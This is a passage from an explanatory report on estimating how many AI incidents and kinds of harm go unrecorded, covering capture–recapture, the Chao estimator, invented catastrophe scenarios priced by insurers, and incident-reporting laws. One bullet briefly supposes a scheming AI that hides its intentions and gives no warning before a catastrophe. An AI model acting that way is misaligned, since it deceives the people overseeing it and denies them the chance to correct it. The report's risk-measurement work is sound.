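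Estimating the total from the overlap between two databases gives too low a number if some incidents are much easier to find than others, even if the databases share no sources. *Whose Risks Count?* (2026), which compares 1,901 AI incidents with companies' disclosures to investors, warns that incident databases overrepresent large, English-speaking companies. Suppose 200 incidents involve famous companies and have a 90% chance of entering each database, while 800 obscure ones have a 10% chance. Each database will hold about 260 incidents, with about 170 in both. The estimate will then be about 398 incidents instead of 1,000.

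Poor matching causes the opposite error. If an analyst fails to recognise half of the 120 shared incidents, the estimate doubles to 2,000. AIAAIC and the AI Incident Database have different data fields (*Advancing Trustworthy AI for Sustainable Development*, 2025), so this is a real danger when matching their entries. An analyst would also need to remove AIAAIC's entries for controversies that harmed nobody before comparing the two.

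Adding sources helps because researchers with three or more lists can try to model how the lists depend on one another. *Probabilistic Estimation of Hidden Migrant Fatalities Along the Central Mediterranean Route* (2026) notes which of several reporting systems recorded each fatal incident and how many people died, then estimates both the unrecorded incidents and the unrecorded deaths. Threat catalogs would similarly need to estimate the harm from missing incidents as well as their number, since a thousand missing frauds could involve $100,000 or $1 billion.

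Researchers are also starting to apply capture–recapture to AI systems themselves. *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (2026) sets out six conditions for using it when logs miss some of what an AI agent did. All of its data is synthetic, so a researcher can check the estimate against the true total, which nobody can know for AI incidents.

### A cheap check on coverage

A simpler test is to collect incidents independently and check whether the catalog contains them. Lee, Yang and colleagues did this for *Deepfakes, Phrenology, Surveillance, and More! A Taxonomy of AI Privacy Risks* (2024) before relying on AIAAIC for their taxonomy. They gathered 15 AI privacy incidents from sources such as social media posts and academic literature. AIAAIC contained 13 of them, and the AI Incident Database contained 5.

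Checking a database's coverage this way is a good habit for anyone who builds a catalog from it, but 15 incidents is a small sample. If the 15 were a random sample, 13 matches would be consistent with AIAAIC covering anywhere from about 62% to 96% of such incidents. All 15 also came from public sources, so the check couldn't detect harms that nobody had made public.

In a second comparison in the same paper, Lee and colleagues randomly sampled entries mentioning privacy from the AI Incident Database and found 30 relevant ones. AIAAIC contained only 17 of these (57%). Both samples are small enough for the two results to be compatible, but the lower one is a good reason not to quote 13 out of 15 as AIAAIC's coverage.

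The missing incidents mostly resembled ones that AIAAIC already had, such as incidents involving the same face recognition technology in a different product. A database can therefore omit many events and still include most *kinds* of event, which is what matters for a catalog's coverage.

### Estimating unseen kinds of harm

The Chao estimator, named after the statistician Anne Chao, gives a minimum for the number of kinds that a set of records has missed. It uses the number of kinds that appear exactly once and the number that appear exactly twice:

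*unseen kinds* ≥ (*kinds seen once*)² / (2 × *kinds seen twice*)

Suppose, again with invented numbers, that ten kinds of harm appear once in a database and five appear twice. The estimate is 10² / (2 × 5) = 10, so at least ten more kinds have occurred without reaching the database. If nearly every kind had appeared several times, the estimate would be close to zero. If the database had missed many rare kinds by chance, it would probably have recorded some equally rare ones just once.

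If kinds turn up at random, each λ times on average, the expected numbers of kinds seen zero, one and two times are in the ratio 1 : λ : λ²/2. Squaring the second number and dividing by twice the third, as the formula does, gives the first, which is the number of unseen kinds. When some kinds are rarer than others, more go unseen than the formula predicts, so its result is a minimum.

This minimum is fragile, though, because it depends on what an editor counts as a kind. If an editor merges the ten kinds seen once into five broader ones, each with two records, the estimate falls to zero even though no new harm has been found. Applying the estimator to the MIT repository's 24 subdomains would also give zero, because the subdomains are so broad that even AI welfare appears in two of the 74 frameworks. Unnoticed duplicates can also lower the estimate. If three of the ten single records had one,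 the estimate would drop from ten to about three.

The estimator also gives only the number of missing kinds, without identifying them. Finding them means searching somewhere new, such as users' posts, or examining old failures in a new way. *RiskLens* (Tang, Zhang and Huang, 2026) takes the second approach. Its system compares an AI product with 2,034 incidents from AIAAIC, using features such as the technology, the setting and the intended users, and suggests past failures that might recur in the product. After 21 people tried the system and pointed out considerations it lacked, the researchers added 13 features, including vulnerable groups and existing safeguards.

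In the original tests, a language model preferred the system's suggestions to a generic alternative's 86.2% of the time. But a language model had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system, and a preferred suggestion isn't necessarily one that a product team would have missed. The system could still help a small company that has never heard of most AI incidents, though it can't suggest a failure that AIAAIC doesn't contain.

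### Catastrophes that have never happened

All of these estimates cover only events that had some chance of entering a database. However many databases there are, their overlap contains no information about catastrophes that haven't happened, or about harms that always fail one of the six filters, such as those that nobody ever connects with AI.

Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025), in *Dark Speculation*, propose inventing such catastrophes and asking insurance specialists to price them. They borrow the idea from an American terrorism insurance programme, which asks insurers to estimate their losses from a fictional car bomb that spreads radioactive caesium over part of Atlanta. The insurers receive the exact street corner, the amount of explosive and the direction of the wind. For AI, the procedure would run in repeated rounds:

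1. **Write.** An insurer, non-profit organisation or government agency writes a detailed story of an AI catastrophe, including the actions that could have prevented it.
2. **Estimate.** A separate group of underwriters estimates how likely the event is over a given period and how much it would cost.
3. **Update.** The underwriters also revise their estimates for events that have really happened.
4. **Publish.** The agency combines the estimates, publishes them with the story, and starts another round.

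In this scheme, every possible catastrophe is unimagined, imagined or observed. An unimagined catastrophe becomes imagined when someone writes a story about it, and a catastrophe becomes observed if it happens. Carpenter and colleagues assume that a catastrophe never moves back to an earlier category.

In their mathematical model, catastrophes of a given type arrive at random, at an average rate of *λ* a year, and cost *ξ* each on average, so the expected loss is *λξ* a year. An analyst who doesn't write stories notices only a fraction *π* of the imagined risk and underestimates the loss by (1 − *π*)*λξ*. For example, if an invented catastrophe has a rate of 0.01 a year and would cost $20 billion, the expected loss is $200 million a year. An analyst who notices only a quarter of that risk without writing stories underestimates the loss by $150 million a year.

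This result nearly follows from the assumptions. If the imagined risks are real and the underwriters are right on average, leaving those risks out is bound to make the total too low. The proposal's value therefore depends on whether the assumptions hold, and the paper argues for them with mathematics rather than a trial:

- **Nobody forgets an imagined event.** Britain's pandemic planners are a discouraging precedent. They kept the estimate of 200 deaths from an emerging disease and largely lost the experts' warning that came with it.
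- **Catastrophes arrive at random and at a steady rate.** This is doubtful when AI's abilities change so quickly. Carpenter and colleagues suggest that it may suit a scheming AI, which would avoid giving any warning, and they also describe a version in which new risks start at different times.
- **The underwriters' errors average zero.** Tetlock's political experts raised their probabilities after imagining futures in detail, so errors could well lean towards too much risk. Having separate writers and underwriters should help, since people may be less attached to a story they didn't write, but the underwriters still have to read it.

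The model is also designed to apply stories and estimates only to sudden jumps in risk, although it includes a term for slow losses. A catalog-maker who adopted the procedure could add many well-described disasters but nothing about fading skills or power concentrating in a few companies. Carpenter and colleagues warn that people who speculate regularly may become too confident that they have imagined nearly everything.

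The idea is still worth trying, because the alternative is often an informal guess. A sensible pilot would give some underwriters the full story and others a one-line description of the same event. If the first group gave much higher probabilities, the organisers would know that the story was affecting the estimates.

### What companies must report

For harms that have happened, a more direct remedy is to make companies report them. Several laws now do this or soon will. The table shows the status of each. The European dates come from Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), and most of the rest comes from Mengesha and colleagues (May 2026).

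| Law | Timing | Who reports | What they report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Main rules apply from 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in certain regulated products | Mainly companies that provide the systems | Serious incidents |
| EU AI Act, most advanced general-purpose models | Not part of that delay | Companies that provide the models | Serious incidents |
| California's SB 53 | In force | A handful of leading developers | Catastrophic harms, security breaches and loss of control |
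| New York's RAISE Act | From January 2027 | A handful of leading developers | Much the same as in California |

The European delay comes from the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in the summer of 2026. The amendments may not have changed the start date for reporting serious incidents. That duty is in Article 73 of the AI Act, and the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) said it would apply from August 2026. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the new dates cover chapter III, sections 1 to 3, and Article 73 is in a different chapter. But Article 73 applies to high-risk systems, and lawmakers postponed the rules that classify and regulate those systems, so few reports seem likely before December 2027.

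Article 55 separately requires reports of serious incidents involving general-purpose models with "systemic risk". The Commission published its form for these reports on 4 November 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published reporting template for serious incidents*.

These reporting requirements may not help anyone outside government build a better catalog. Mengesha and colleagues point out that the EU reports go to different national and European authorities, and that nothing requires the reports to be combined or shared publicly, although Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025) lists transparency among the aims of the Commission's draft guidance on Article 73. The California and New York laws don't require public disclosure of reports either. The Omnibus should at least make the European reports less scattered. Orrick reports that the EU's AI Office will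 receive those about AI systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, and about systems within very large online platforms and search engines.

The American laws leave out nearly all mundane harms by design, since they cover only a few developers and extreme events. European law is broader. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* gives discriminatory loan approvals as an example of what banks would have to report. So the law could cover the credit model that marks down certain postcodes, which news-based databases are very likely to miss. But the lender would first have to notice the pattern, because a reporting duty mostly affects the disclosure filter and does much less for detection and attribution.

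Many other everyday harms would still go unreported. A user may grow dependent on a chatbot, a programmer may lose the ability to find bugs, and a delivery driver may lose points because of a mistimed order, without anything a company would recognise as a serious incident. Mengesha and colleagues say the European definition excludes many harms that are serious by a common-sense standard.

Legislators can also fill a gap directly. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), the legal text of the Omnibus, expands the AI Act's list of banned practices to include AI systems that make child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent. The bans have applied since 2 December 2026. The regulation attributes the change partly to the "widespread use" of such systems since the original Act passed in 2024, so lawmakers added them only after many people had been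 harmed.

American companies have to report a self-driving car's crash if the automated system was active within 30 seconds of it and the crash met set conditions, such as an airbag going off or someone going to hospital. These conditions are much easier to apply than a general test of seriousness. But the rule provides only the number of crashes, so Mengesha and colleagues had to combine an industry association's estimates with Waymo's public announcements to get the miles driven. A law that also required companies to report how much people use their systems would make the incident count far more useful.

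For harms that are very common, private or diffuse, Mengesha and colleagues recommend surveys and company data instead of individual reports. A survey could ask a random sample of teenagers whether anyone had made a fake nude image of them, without waiting for a school, the police or a journalist to get involved. Company data would help with harms that happen in private conversations, but companies currently choose whether to publish it. OpenAI published the 0.15% figure behind the self-harm estimate, but as of May 2026, Google had published no equivalent for Gemini, the second most used chatbot.
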